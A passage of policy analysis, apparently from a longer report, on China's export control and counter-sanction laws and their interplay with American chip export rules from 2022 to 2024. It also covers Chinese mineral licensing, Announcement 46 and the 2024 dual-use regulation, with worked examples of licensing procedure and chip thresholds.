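It is unclear whether Chinese officials may visit end users abroad to check on them. Article 17 provides for "assessment and inspection" but does not specify where. Some Chinese law firms think this includes visits abroad. CISTEC doubts it, partly because China had itself objected to American inspectors making such visits. Article 32 supports that objection by barring anyone in China from giving parties overseas export control information that could endanger national security or interests. An American official who wants to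 verify how a Chinese factory uses a licensed machine therefore needs the Chinese government's consent.

Article 18 creates the Control List, a list of foreign importers and end users whom officials may bar from receiving controlled items. (The official translation calls it both a "restricted namelist" and "the control list", and also uses the second term for the list of goods.) Officials can add a party that breaks the end-use requirements, uses a controlled item for terrorism or may endanger national security or interests. The last ground requires no breach of Chinese law, which makes it similar to the test for the American Entity List. Exporters may trade with a listed party only in special circumstances and with permission. A party that has corrected its conduct may apply for removal.

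The Control List is narrower than the American Entity List on which it was modelled. CISTEC cites a reading by the Chinese law firm Global Law Office that it stops trade only in the relevant controlled items, whereas an Entity List entry can cover everything subject to the EAR, including office software. In addition, the Control List's prohibition applies to exporters, so it does not obviously stop a company in a third country from passing Chinese goods to a listed party, as Zhao observed of the 2019 draft.

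The fines rise with the value of the trade. A company that exports controlled goods worth 2 million yuan without a licence faces a fine of five to ten times that sum, or 10 to 20 million yuan, and loses its illegal gains. For a forbidden sale of the same value to a party on the Control List, the fine is 20 to 40 million yuan. Banks, carriers and online platforms that knowingly help are also liable. Officials may refuse the exporter's licence applications for five years, and criminal charges are possible. A company denied a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and cannot be challenged in court.

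These penalties mostly concern exporters and their helpers. Article 44 extends liability to any organisation or person outside China who breaks the law's provisions in a way that endangers China's security and interests or obstructs its international obligations. It does not specify a foreigner's duties or the punishment. CISTEC called the article wholly unintelligible as legislation. A foreign firm would still have reason to worry if it had a factory or bank account in China, or if it needed Chinese materials, since officials can add it to the Control List. Article 44 has little force against a firm without such ties to China.

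Article 45 contains what remained of the re-export rule. It subjects the transit, transshipment and "re-export" of controlled items to the "relevant provisions" of the law, without saying which ones apply. Given the words around it, "re-export" might mean only moving goods through a Chinese port. CISTEC thought China was more likely to use the word later as the basis for American-style rules.

Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures "according to the actual circumstances" against a country or region that endangers its national security or interests "by abusing export control measures". The law does not define abuse or name a body to decide when it has occurred. It also does not require countermeasures to be proportionate or to take the form of export controls. Hogan Lovells considers "abuse" broader than the "discriminatory" measures of the 2017 draft, since China could consider a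 control abusive even if it applied equally to all countries.

The article added less legal power than its wording suggests. China's Foreign Trade Law already allowed retaliation against discriminatory trade measures, as Covington noted when the clause disappeared from the 2019 draft, and Zhao thought the clause unnecessary because officials could tighten controls on the country concerned. The article matters because it makes retaliation an explicit function of the export control system. An official who restricts a mineral in response to an American chip rule no longer has to present the measure as non-proliferation or environmental protection.

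### Who decides

Article 5 of the law gives export control to the departments of the State Council and the Central Military Commission that already had duties in this area, rather than to a single agency comparable to BIS. It calls these departments the "state export control authorities". MOFCOM handles dual-use items, the defence industry regulator and the military's equipment department handle arms, and a coordinating mechanism deals with major issues. The official explanation of 2019 presents this arrangement as a deliberate choice to keep the existing division of labour. It also says that the Justice Ministry had revised the draft with 55 other bodies, including the Central Military Commission's legal office.

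The Central Military Commission has a formal role in the largest decisions. The State Council, alone or together with the commission, must approve major export control policies, temporary controls and bans. Major arms exports always need approval from both. The law does not specify when a dual-use measure must go to the commission as well as the State Council, so an outsider cannot tell from the text whether the military has approved a given mineral control. Xi chairs the commission, and the premier heads the State Council. The American Defense Department, by comparison, has one vote among several on Entity List additions.

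### The list for firms that cut off Chinese customers

The Export Control Law governs exports from China, so it offers little against a foreign company that stops selling to a Chinese one. In May 2019, two weeks after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, MOFCOM announced an Unreliable Entity List for such companies. It issued the rules for the list on 19 September 2020.

MOFCOM can list a foreign firm that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also list one that breaches "normal" market principles and seriously damages a Chinese company by breaking off normal transactions with it or discriminating against it. The penalties extend well beyond controlled items. Officials can bar a listed firm from trading with or investing in China, fine it, and refuse its staff entry or residence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Issues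 New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), the grounds for listing are much broader than those of the American Entity List.

A Japanese supplier that stops shipping components to Huawei because BIS requires a licence has exported nothing from China, so the Export Control Law's penalties for exporters do not apply. Under the September rules, however, it could lose its Chinese sales and the right to expand its Chinese factory. If it ignores BIS instead, it risks being placed on the Entity List. CISTEC warned companies that they could face such conflicting demands from the two governments. According to Hogan Lovells, the September rules appear to guarantee removal from their list to a firm that corrects its conduct within a grace period, whereas removal from the Control List is at the authorities' discretion.

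### The technology catalogue and TikTok

China had for years kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export under its foreign trade legislation. Nobody may export a technology in the prohibited category, and exporting a restricted one requires a licence. Unlike the dual-use lists, the catalogue can include technologies with no possible military use, so it can protect commercial know-how.

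On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business. Two weeks later MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology amended the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added technologies in fields including 3D printing, drones and cryptography, along with speech synthesis and algorithms that recommend content to users based on their data. ByteDance could still sell the brand and the user accounts, but it would now need a Chinese licence to transfer TikTok's main asset, its recommendation algorithm.

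The catalogue does not mention TikTok, and the Congressional Research Service suggests only that the amendment "may reflect an effort to influence" the American terms. The timing makes that likely, though many of the other additions are unrelated to social media. In practice, the amendment let Beijing veto a sale that Washington had ordered, before China's legislature had passed the Export Control Law.

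### Blocking foreign rules and answering sanctions

MOFCOM's blocking rules of 9 January 2021 concern compliance with foreign law. They apply when a foreign state's extraterritorial measures unjustifiably stop Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. The European Union has had a similar statute since 1996.

A Chinese company that runs into such a measure has 30 days to report it to MOFCOM, which leads a group of ministries in assessing it. If they find the measure unjustified, MOFCOM can issue an order forbidding people to comply with it. A Chinese firm that loses business because another company complies anyway may sue that company, unless MOFCOM has granted it an exemption. The government may also support companies that suffer losses abroad for obeying the order.

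An American rule that stops a Korean foundry from making chips for Huawei seems to fit the description, since it restricts trade between China and a third country. But a damages claim would be of limited use against a foundry with no assets in China, and Huawei could not get the chips through a court judgment. The rules put more pressure on banks and multinationals that operate in both China and the United States.

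The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed on 10 June 2021. Xi had called in November 2020 for using legal means to defend China's sovereignty, security and interests. Shine's *Legislation to counter foreign sanctions* reports that Li Zhanshu, who chaired the Standing Committee, promised in March 2021 to "upgrade our legal toolkit" against foreign sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for extraterritorial measures. The legislature passed the law after two readings without ever publishing a draft, whereas the Export Control Law had gone through three readings and three public consultations in three years.

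Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, when a foreign state uses its own laws to contain China or discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations, the government may list anyone who directly or indirectly helped to devise or carry out the measures. It may also target listed people's spouses and close relatives, the organisations they run, and the senior managers of listed organisations. Officials can refuse them visas, expel them, freeze their property in China and forbid anyone in China to deal with them, and these decisions are final. The Export Control Law allows the government to cut off a foreign company's supply of Chinese goods, but it provides for none of these measures, so it could not be used to freeze the bank account of an official who drafted an American rule.

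Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Injured parties can sue for compensation. Unlike the blocking rules, this article applies without an order from MOFCOM, so a company that refuses a Chinese customer because of American controls may already be breaking Chinese law.

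## American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls, 2022 to 2024

### The chip rules of October 2022

The American measures against ZTE and Huawei each applied to a named company. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports of a whole class of chips, and the equipment for making them, to all of China. Allen and Goldston describe this as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. BIS had prepared for it in the preceding months by restricting particular AI chips company by company.

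The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met both of two tests. The first measured calculating speed. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication puts both on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800. Under the second test, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This speed matters because chips that train a large AI model together constantly share their results. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial and expected about 1,600 extra applications a year.

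BIS also required licences for many items going into Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

Other parts of the package concerned China's ability to make chips itself. BIS listed certain advanced manufacturing machines and required a licence for anything subject to the EAR that was going to a Chinese plant producing advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the thresholds for such a plant:

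- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or better, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned plants and judged those for plants owned by multinationals case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if every item involved was foreign. Allen and Goldston point out that this restriction on people had traditionally covered only help with weapons of mass destruction. BIS extended it by reasoning that help with advanced chips could amount to help with such weapons.

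BIS created two versions of the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made goods, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. It also widened the range of foreign-made goods that needed a licence for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including chip designers, universities and national supercomputing centres. A Chinese company that used certain American software to design an advanced chip also needed an American licence to send the design from China to a foundry abroad.

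On the same day BIS set deadlines for foreign governments to allow its inspections. If a host government had not allowed a check on a buyer within 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days without a check it would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. China's Export Control Law makes such checks depend on the Chinese government's consent, so Chinese companies could now lose American supplies because their own government delayed a check.

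### The military argument and its critics

BIS justified the rules mainly on military grounds. It argued that the Chinese armed forces were using advanced computing systems to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, to improve radar and jamming, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In 2023 it added that advanced chips could train AI models for uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition and cyberattacks.

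BIS needed a further reason to restrict sales to civilian companies, and it relied on "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the defence sector. If an exporter cannot tell which Chinese customers will pass a chip or its products to the military, a rule that depends on the exporter's knowledge will miss many of them. A rule for the whole country avoids this problem, but it also blocks many civilian uses.

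The 2022 rule gives more specific evidence for supercomputers than for AI. BIS names two machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology built with American processors, and says they "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". For AI, it mostly describes types of military use without identifying programmes.

Some American officials also described a broader aim. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and chip design, and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Her remark makes it harder to present the controls as narrow, and the aim she described resembles that of slowing Chinese industrial growth, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended in 1957. The remark does not show that the military argument was a pretext, because a general lead in computing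 has military value.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered practical objections from companies and other commenters in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that other firms would stop legitimate trade to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would take the business American firms lost. Several commenters complained that BIS had not consulted industry properly. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, but it simplified the rule and agreed that controls imposed by one country alone can disadvantage that country's companies.

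American officials also worried about acting alone. According to Allen and Goldston, one official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, later agreed to restrict its export too.

### The October 2023 revision and a worked example

American chip designers responded to the 2022 rule by selling China slightly weaker chips. Nvidia made one of these, the A800, by reducing the rate at which its A100, a leading AI chip of the time, exchanged data with other chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 calculated just as fast as the A100 but needed no licence, because its data exchange rate was below the rule's threshold. BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

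On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data exchange test and replaced its measure of speed with *total processing performance*, which is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and such steps make up most of the computation in AI models. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations.

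By Nvidia's published specifications, the A800 can perform 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, which is above 4,800, so the chip now needed a licence. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS does not count it.)

Under a limit on speed alone, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. BIS therefore added *performance density*, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits with non-planar transistors. The A800 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. If Nvidia split the design into three equal chips, each would have a total processing performance of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the same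 density. The three chips would still need licences, because their density exceeds the new limit of 5.92, which applies to any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of at least 1,600.

The thresholds for data-centre chips were as follows:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
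| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |

Notification meant that the exporter told BIS about the sale in advance. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether it could go ahead without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Chips for consumer products such as games were exempt below a performance of 4,800 and needed notification above that level. A designer could still avoid all four rows of the table by lowering a chip's performance and increasing its area. For example, a data-centre chip with a performance of 2,300 and an area of 800 square millimetres would have a density of about 2.9 and need neither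 a licence nor a notification. It would be less than half as fast as an A800 of nearly the same size.

The revision also addressed purchases through other countries by extending the licence requirement to more than 40 destinations, with a presumption of denial for those under an American arms embargo and a presumption of approval for most of the others. After reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, BIS began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, and required foundries to get a licence to make chips for them.

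For a year, however, Chinese companies had been able to buy the weaker chips legally. Allen and Goldston report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800, which had been unrestricted until this revision.

### December 2024: memory, equipment and exemptions for partners

The third package, of 2 December 2024, targeted China's ability to produce advanced chips, which BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* it intended to "further impair". BIS added 140 entries to the Entity List and changed 14 others (Alston & Bird, 2024). The additions included nearly every major Chinese supplier of chipmaking equipment and materials, and investment firms that had bought foreign chip companies. Kharon's *US Imposes New Export Controls on China's Semiconductor Industry* counts 24 types of manufacturing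 equipment and three types of software among the newly controlled items.

The rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time. This memory consists of stacked chips placed close to the processor. A fast AI chip is of little use without it, because the processor would have to wait for data. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the rule in effect banned sales to China of HBM2E, a generation of this memory, and anything more advanced. Huawei was using HBM2E from the South Korean company Samsung in its Ascend 910B AI processor, and no Chinese company could yet make it. Chinese chip designers had reportedly been stockpiling it since early 2024, and BIS gave suppliers another month before the restriction took effect.

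BIS also widened its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment. One new version of the foreign direct product rule covered advanced chipmaking machines bound for China. A second covered a much broader range of equipment and parts for 16 organisations whose Entity List entries carried a special footnote. These included subsidiaries of SMIC, China's leading foundry, and plants that worked closely with Huawei. Both came with the zero threshold for American chips described earlier, so almost any modern machine of the listed types was subject to the EAR.

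BIS then exempted countries that could impose similar controls themselves. Japan and the Netherlands had already done so for most of the equipment. Germany was exempt although it had resisted, but Rhodium Group noted that the United States could revoke the exemption if Germany did not adopt matching controls. South Korean and Singaporean suppliers needed American licences until their governments adopted equivalent controls, and companies in Taiwan, Malaysia and Israel also needed them. The exemption gave other governments a reason to adopt the American restrictions, because they could then license their own companies' exports.

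Rhodium Group doubted that the package would stop China from becoming self-reliant. Earlier controls had led Chinese plants to stockpile foreign machines and, in its view, had accelerated the government's campaign to replace foreign suppliers. The stockpiling is easier to demonstrate. The average price of the lithography systems China imported more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024, while the price of comparable ASML machines rose by about 20 percent worldwide, which suggests that Chinese buyers had moved to more advanced models. It is harder to tell how much the controls accelerated self-reliance, since Xi Jinping had made it a priority by 2018. Rhodium Group also noted that BIS had left ChangXin Memory Technologies off the Entity List, although many considered it China's best hope of making high-bandwidth memory.

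### Chinese mineral licensing, 2023 and 2024

China filed a WTO complaint against the first chip rules in December 2022 but introduced no new mineral controls until almost nine months after the rules. It then tightened its mineral controls five times in a year and a half.

| Date | United States and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First chip rules | |
| 30 June 2023 | Dutch controls on advanced chipmaking machines published | |
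| 3 July 2023 | | Licensing of gallium and germanium announced |
| 17 October 2023 | Second chip rules | |
| 20 October 2023 | | Wider licensing of graphite announced |
| 21 December 2023 | | Rare earth technology controls revised |
| 15 August 2024 | | Licensing of antimony and superhard materials announced |
| 2 December 2024 | Third chip rules | |
| 3 December 2024 | | Announcement 46 |

The three licensing orders before Announcement 46 applied to exports to every country but did not ban any. Exporters had to apply to MOFCOM for a license and identify the end user and end use, as the Export Control Law requires. The ministry cited national security and interests as the basis for the orders and said they did not target any particular country. Taken at face value, this wording describes ordinary security regulation, so the argument that the orders were retaliation rests mostly on their timing.

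MOFCOM announced export licensing requirements for gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its controls, and Japan's took effect later that month. The timing suggests that the requirements may have been a response. If so, they were probably aimed at America's partners as well as Washington. Allen and Goldston note that Chinese officials repeatedly threatened countries that were considering joining the American controls.

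China may also have imposed the control as industrial policy, to help its manufacturers. When licensing delays exports, more metal stays in China and its price there falls relative to the price abroad. But China could have done this at any time after the Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, so this motive is a weaker explanation for why officials chose that week than for why they might have wanted the control.

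Graphite is the main material in the negative electrodes of lithium-ion batteries. The graphite order came three days after the second American chip rules, but officials probably took longer than that to draft it. China had kept some graphite products under temporary control since 2006, and the new order also lifted controls on five less sensitive types used in basic industries such as steelmaking, which looks like a routine revision. Chinese battery makers also stood to gain if foreign competitors found graphite harder to obtain. Officials may well have had the order ready and timed its release to look like a response, though the timing could also be a coincidence.

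In December 2023, China prohibited exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths and for making rare earth metals, alloys and certain magnets. It did this by revising the technology catalogue it had used in the TikTok case. Retaliation explains this measure less well than it explains the other mineral controls of the period. Officials had published a draft a year earlier, so the date of the final version is weak evidence of their motives. The prohibition protected China's industry by making it harder for other countries to build competing refineries and magnet plants. It also preserved the foreign dependence that Xi had described in 2020 as a deterrent.

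China announced its antimony export controls on 15 August 2024, according to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. The United States had issued no major chip rule in the preceding weeks. Antimony's military uses gave MOFCOM a plausible security reason for the controls, and Chinese makers of solar glass also need the metal. The same order covered superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond for cutting and grinding, and some equipment for making them.

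Qiao-Franco and colleagues conclude that the Chinese system exists primarily for deterrence and coercion in economic conflict, with industrial policy as a secondary aim. That ranking may be too neat for 2023 and early 2024, when the two aims usually supported the same measures. Whatever their original purpose, the licensing orders gave officials lists of controlled products, a procedure for identifying foreign buyers and the power to refuse each sale, all of which they would need for retaliation. Officials used that power against one country in Announcement 46.

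### Announcement 46

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the order on 3 December 2024, the day after the third American package. It is less than a page long and has two numbered clauses, which differ in scope and strictness. The wording below comes from a translation of *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

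Clause I of the order prohibits exports of dual-use items "to U.S. military users or for military uses". It covers everything on China's dual-use list, not just minerals, and allows no exceptions. The order does not define a military user. A U.S. Navy shipyard would clearly qualify, but a private company that makes both airliners and fighter aircraft might count as a military user in all its business or only when it builds the fighters.

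Under Clause II, exports of controlled forms of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States are "in principle" not permitted, even for civilian use. The IEA's *Strengthening the Export Control of Relevant Dual-Use Items to the United States* takes this to mean that officials will generally deny licences, which would make the clause much like an American presumption of denial. For graphite, the clause requires stricter checks on end users and end uses but imposes no ban.

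For example, if a Chinese company wants to sell gallium to an American maker of phone chargers that has no military business, Clause I does not apply, but MOFCOM will normally refuse the licence under Clause II. MOFCOM might approve a sale of graphite to the same buyer after a closer check. If the buyer is an American missile plant, Clause I prohibits both sales.

The final paragraph of Announcement 46 extends the order beyond China. Any organisation or individual "of any country or region" that breaks these provisions by passing relevant items of Chinese origin to an American organisation or individual will face investigation and legal liability. A Japanese trader who legally buys gallium in China and resells it to a factory in Texas could break Chinese law, even though the resale takes place entirely outside China. The United States has long applied this kind of re-export control to its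 own goods. Announcement 46 gave people abroad a specific duty, whereas Article 44 of the Export Control Law had threatened them with liability without specifying their duties.

The order applies to items "originally produced" in China. It has no content threshold like the de minimis rule, and nothing like the foreign direct product rule. If the Japanese company uses the gallium to make a radar chip in Osaka, the chip is a Japanese product, and the text does not appear to prevent its sale to the United States. It is less clear whether the order covers American companies' foreign subsidiaries, such as an American-owned plant in Malaysia, because Clause II refers to exports "to the United States" while the final paragraph refers to an American organisation. The order also specifies no penalty, so MOFCOM could put pressure on a foreign trader mainly by stopping its Chinese supplies.

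The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for this order than for the earlier steps. China issued it one day after the American rules, and its title names the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) and Rhodium Group both describe it as retaliation. The order cites only national security, national interests and obligations such as non-proliferation, and a ministry spokesperson said it was based on laws including the Export Control Law, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024). But the ministry also accused the United States that day of abusing export controls, and Article 48 of the Export Control Law allows countermeasures on that ground.

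Under Announcement 46, Japanese and German buyers could still apply for licences on the previous terms, so the order moved supplies away from American customers without necessarily leaving more for Chinese ones. Industrial policy therefore does not explain it well. A government that wanted to keep gallium for its own factories would restrict exports to all countries, as China had done with its rare earth quotas.

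Clause II was also easy to use in negotiations because it applied to only one country. China suspended it in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but Clause I, the ban on exports to American military users, remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

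## The dual-use regulation of December 2024 compared with the American rules

The State Council's Dual-Use Regulation took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before Announcement 46. It supplies the procedures that the Export Control Law had left open and replaces four older sets of rules, on nuclear dual-use goods, missile technology, biological agents and chemicals. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published an English translation of the regulation's 50 articles, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls for Dual-Use* (2026). These apply to exports from mainland China, including shipments to Hong Kong and Macau, but not to exports from those two territories, as Covington notes.

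### The unified item list

MOFCOM published a single list of controlled items on 15 November 2024. Until then, exporters had to search the lists attached to several regulations and more than ten announcements. The merged list added no new items at first. According to CISTEC, MOFCOM's spokesperson said that the list had about 700 items and that this was markedly fewer than other major countries control.

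Every entry has a five-character code. In 1C905, the entry for dysprosium, the 1 stands for the special materials sector, and the C marks a material rather than equipment, software or technology. The 9 gives the reason for control, and 05 is a serial number. MOFCOM's unified list uses seven digits for the reason:

- 0: conventional weapons
- 1: missiles and other means of delivering weapons of mass destruction
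- 2: nuclear non-proliferation
- 3: chemical and biological weapons
- 4: monitored chemicals
- 5: temporary control
- 9: other national security factors

The 0 after the letter in gallium's code, 3C001, links it to conventional weapons, and the 1 in graphite's code, 1C108, links it to missiles. The seven rare earths that China added in April 2025 all have a 9 in that position, so their codes show very little about why China controls them.

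Squire Patton Boggs' *China Releases Consolidated Dual-use Items Control List* (2024) compares the Chinese list's codes to American ones, while CISTEC finds that the numbering largely follows the European Union's list. Both can be right, because the American and European lists share a structure. China left out two parts of the American system. The first is the country chart, which BIS uses to show which destinations require a licence for each reason for control. Without one, a item on China's list generally needs a licence for every destination. The second is jurisdiction over goods that are on no list, which the United States keeps under the code EAR99. Even an American desk lamp is subject to the EAR, though it can go almost anywhere without a licence. China's system covers unlisted goods only when the catch-all applies.

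A list of 700 items can still cover a lot of trade. Under its general notes, an entry without technical limits covers every variety of the item. The entry for magnets containing dysprosium sets no minimum content, so it appears to cover magnets with very little of the metal. BIS's chip rules, by contrast, use performance thresholds that a designer can calculate and stay below.

### One licence, from the order to the port

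Suppose a magnet maker in Ganzhou, in southern China, receives an order from a German company that makes cordless power tools. The magnets are the common neodymium-iron-boron type, with some added dysprosium.

The Chinese company must first classify the goods. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists such magnets under 1C905.a, so they need a licence. If unsure, the company can ask MOFCOM, which has to answer "in a timely fashion" but has no fixed deadline. Finished motors would be a harder case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, MOFCOM's guidance exempts electronic components and products made by further processing the magnets. But the unified list also covers a controlled item inside another product if it is a main component that someone could remove and use for something else. The list does not define "main component". An exporter who put loose magnets in a token housing would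 take a considerable risk, since the Regulation punishes attempts to avoid licensing by modifying goods or splitting them into parts.

The company then applies to MOFCOM, normally through the ministry's online platform. In March 2025 MOFCOM published a guide to the form with 66 questions and answers, many of them about minerals, as CISTEC describes. Article 16 of the Regulation requires these documents:

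- proof of identity for the company's legal representative, main manager and agent
- the contract
- a technical description or test report
- documents certifying the end user and end use
- anything else that MOFCOM asks for

Only the Chinese exporter can apply, but much of the information has to come from Germany. Zhou (2026), a lawyer who advises European buyers, lists end-use declarations and technical specifications among the documents buyers supply, and says incomplete or inconsistent files are among the most common causes of delay. The toolmaker must also give the end-user promise required by the Export Control Law, and MOFCOM can demand a certificate from the German government.

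Arcesati and Junusova (2025), in *Beijing's rare-earths export licensing system*, cite the Chinese company Innuovo Technology, whose application stated that its magnets were for European wind turbines and not for military use. They also report that several European companies fear Chinese authorities could use the process to collect industrial intelligence. This is plausible given how much technical detail the applications contain, though Arcesati and Junusova report no case of misuse.

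A single licence covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence lasts up to three years and covers repeated exports to one or more end users. To get a general licence, the exporter needs a working internal compliance system, a record of exporting the item, and fairly stable customers and trade channels. If the Ganzhou company is new to licensing, it will probably have to start with single licences and file a full set of papers for each shipment. MOFCOM told reporters in December 2025 that it had approved a number of general licences for rare earths (MOFCOM (2025)).

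MOFCOM judges each application against the eight factors in the Export Control Law and must decide within 45 working days, which is nine weeks, or longer with public holidays. The period begins when MOFCOM accepts the application, not when the company files it. It excludes any time officials spend classifying the goods, consulting experts or visiting the exporter or end user. If MOFCOM spent 60 working days checking a German factory, for example, the review could lawfully take 105 working days, or 21 weeks. The limit does not apply to exports to buyers on the Watch List, or to exports that have a significant impact on national security and interests and so need approval from the State Council, with or without the Central Military Commission. The Regulation does not provide for automatic approval if MOFCOM misses the deadline.

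Arcesati and Junusova found in September 2025 that decisions could take months, far beyond the official limit. The European Commission's user guide, *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025), describes a platform the Commission set up for companies to register pending applications and customs problems. Arcesati and Junusova consider whether the delays could be due to a shortage of licensing staff at MOFCOM, which fits the recovery in magnet exports to the EU after May 2025, or whether officials were delaying on purpose. Suppliers to Volkswagen, Siemens and Bosch got permits fairly quickly, while defence contractors and small technology companies waited longer and received many refusals.

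This pattern shows that officials were selective, but it is weak evidence of deliberate pressure on Europe, because separating military buyers from civilian ones is the stated purpose of a dual-use control. That purpose does less to explain the delays to small technology firms, although these firms may also have had more trouble assembling the paperwork. MOFCOM later announced a "green channel" for faster approvals to the EU, but in April 2026 Zhou was still advising companies to plan for the standard review time.

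Once the exporter has the licence, it declares the magnets to customs and gives their control code. If customs officers have evidence that undeclared goods may be dual-use items, they question the exporter and can ask MOFCOM to classify the goods, which stay in port in the meantime. After shipping the magnets, the exporter must report on their arrival and use.

If the toolmaker decided to assemble the motors at a subsidiary in Hungary instead, the destination and end user would change, and the exporter would have to stop shipping, return the licence and apply again. According to CISTEC, MOFCOM proposed in September 2025 to treat any shipment that differs from its licence on such points as unlicensed. The ministry can also suspend a valid licence when the factors behind it change significantly, and revoke it if it finds a serious risk to national security and interests. The German buyer therefore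 cannot be sure that a licence will remain usable until it expires.

Some exports need only an export certificate, which the exporter gets by registering with MOFCOM and filling in a form before each shipment. These include goods on their way to or from repair, exhibits returning home after a trade fair, and spare parts for civil aircraft. Squire Patton Boggs compares the certificates to American licence exceptions.

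### Temporary controls and bans

The Export Control Law lets officials place unlisted items under temporary control for up to two years at a time, with no limit on extensions. Article 12 of the Regulation allows only two extensions, so a temporary control can last six years at most. MOFCOM must then drop the control or move the item to the permanent list. China kept some graphite products under temporary control from 2006 to 2023, which the new rule would not have allowed. The cap makes the system a little more predictable, but it does not restrain MOFCOM much, because the ministry can still move items to the permanent list.

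Article 13 repeats the law's power to ban exports of particular items, either entirely or to named destinations and buyers. In 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2018, China had already published lists of goods banned from export to North Korea. On 12 November 2024, three weeks before Announcement 46, the law firm Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) noted that China had no specific controls on dual-use exports to the United States.

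### The Control List and the Watch List

The Export Control Law created the Control List in 2020, but MOFCOM had put no one on it when the Regulation appeared in October 2024. Under the Regulation, a foreign importer or end user may endanger national security and interests in two ways, by using dual-use items in weapons of mass destruction or by being restricted by another Chinese department. Orrick and Covington think the second ground may connect the Control List to the Unreliable Entity List and to sanctions under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If so, a foreign company that Beijing has punished for any reason could also lose its supply of Chinese dual-use items.

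MOFCOM can ban or restrict trade in the relevant items with a listed party, or order exports to stop. The Regulation has no general rule extending a listing to subsidiaries abroad, and MOFCOM added a 50 percent ownership rule only in its rare earth order of October 2025.

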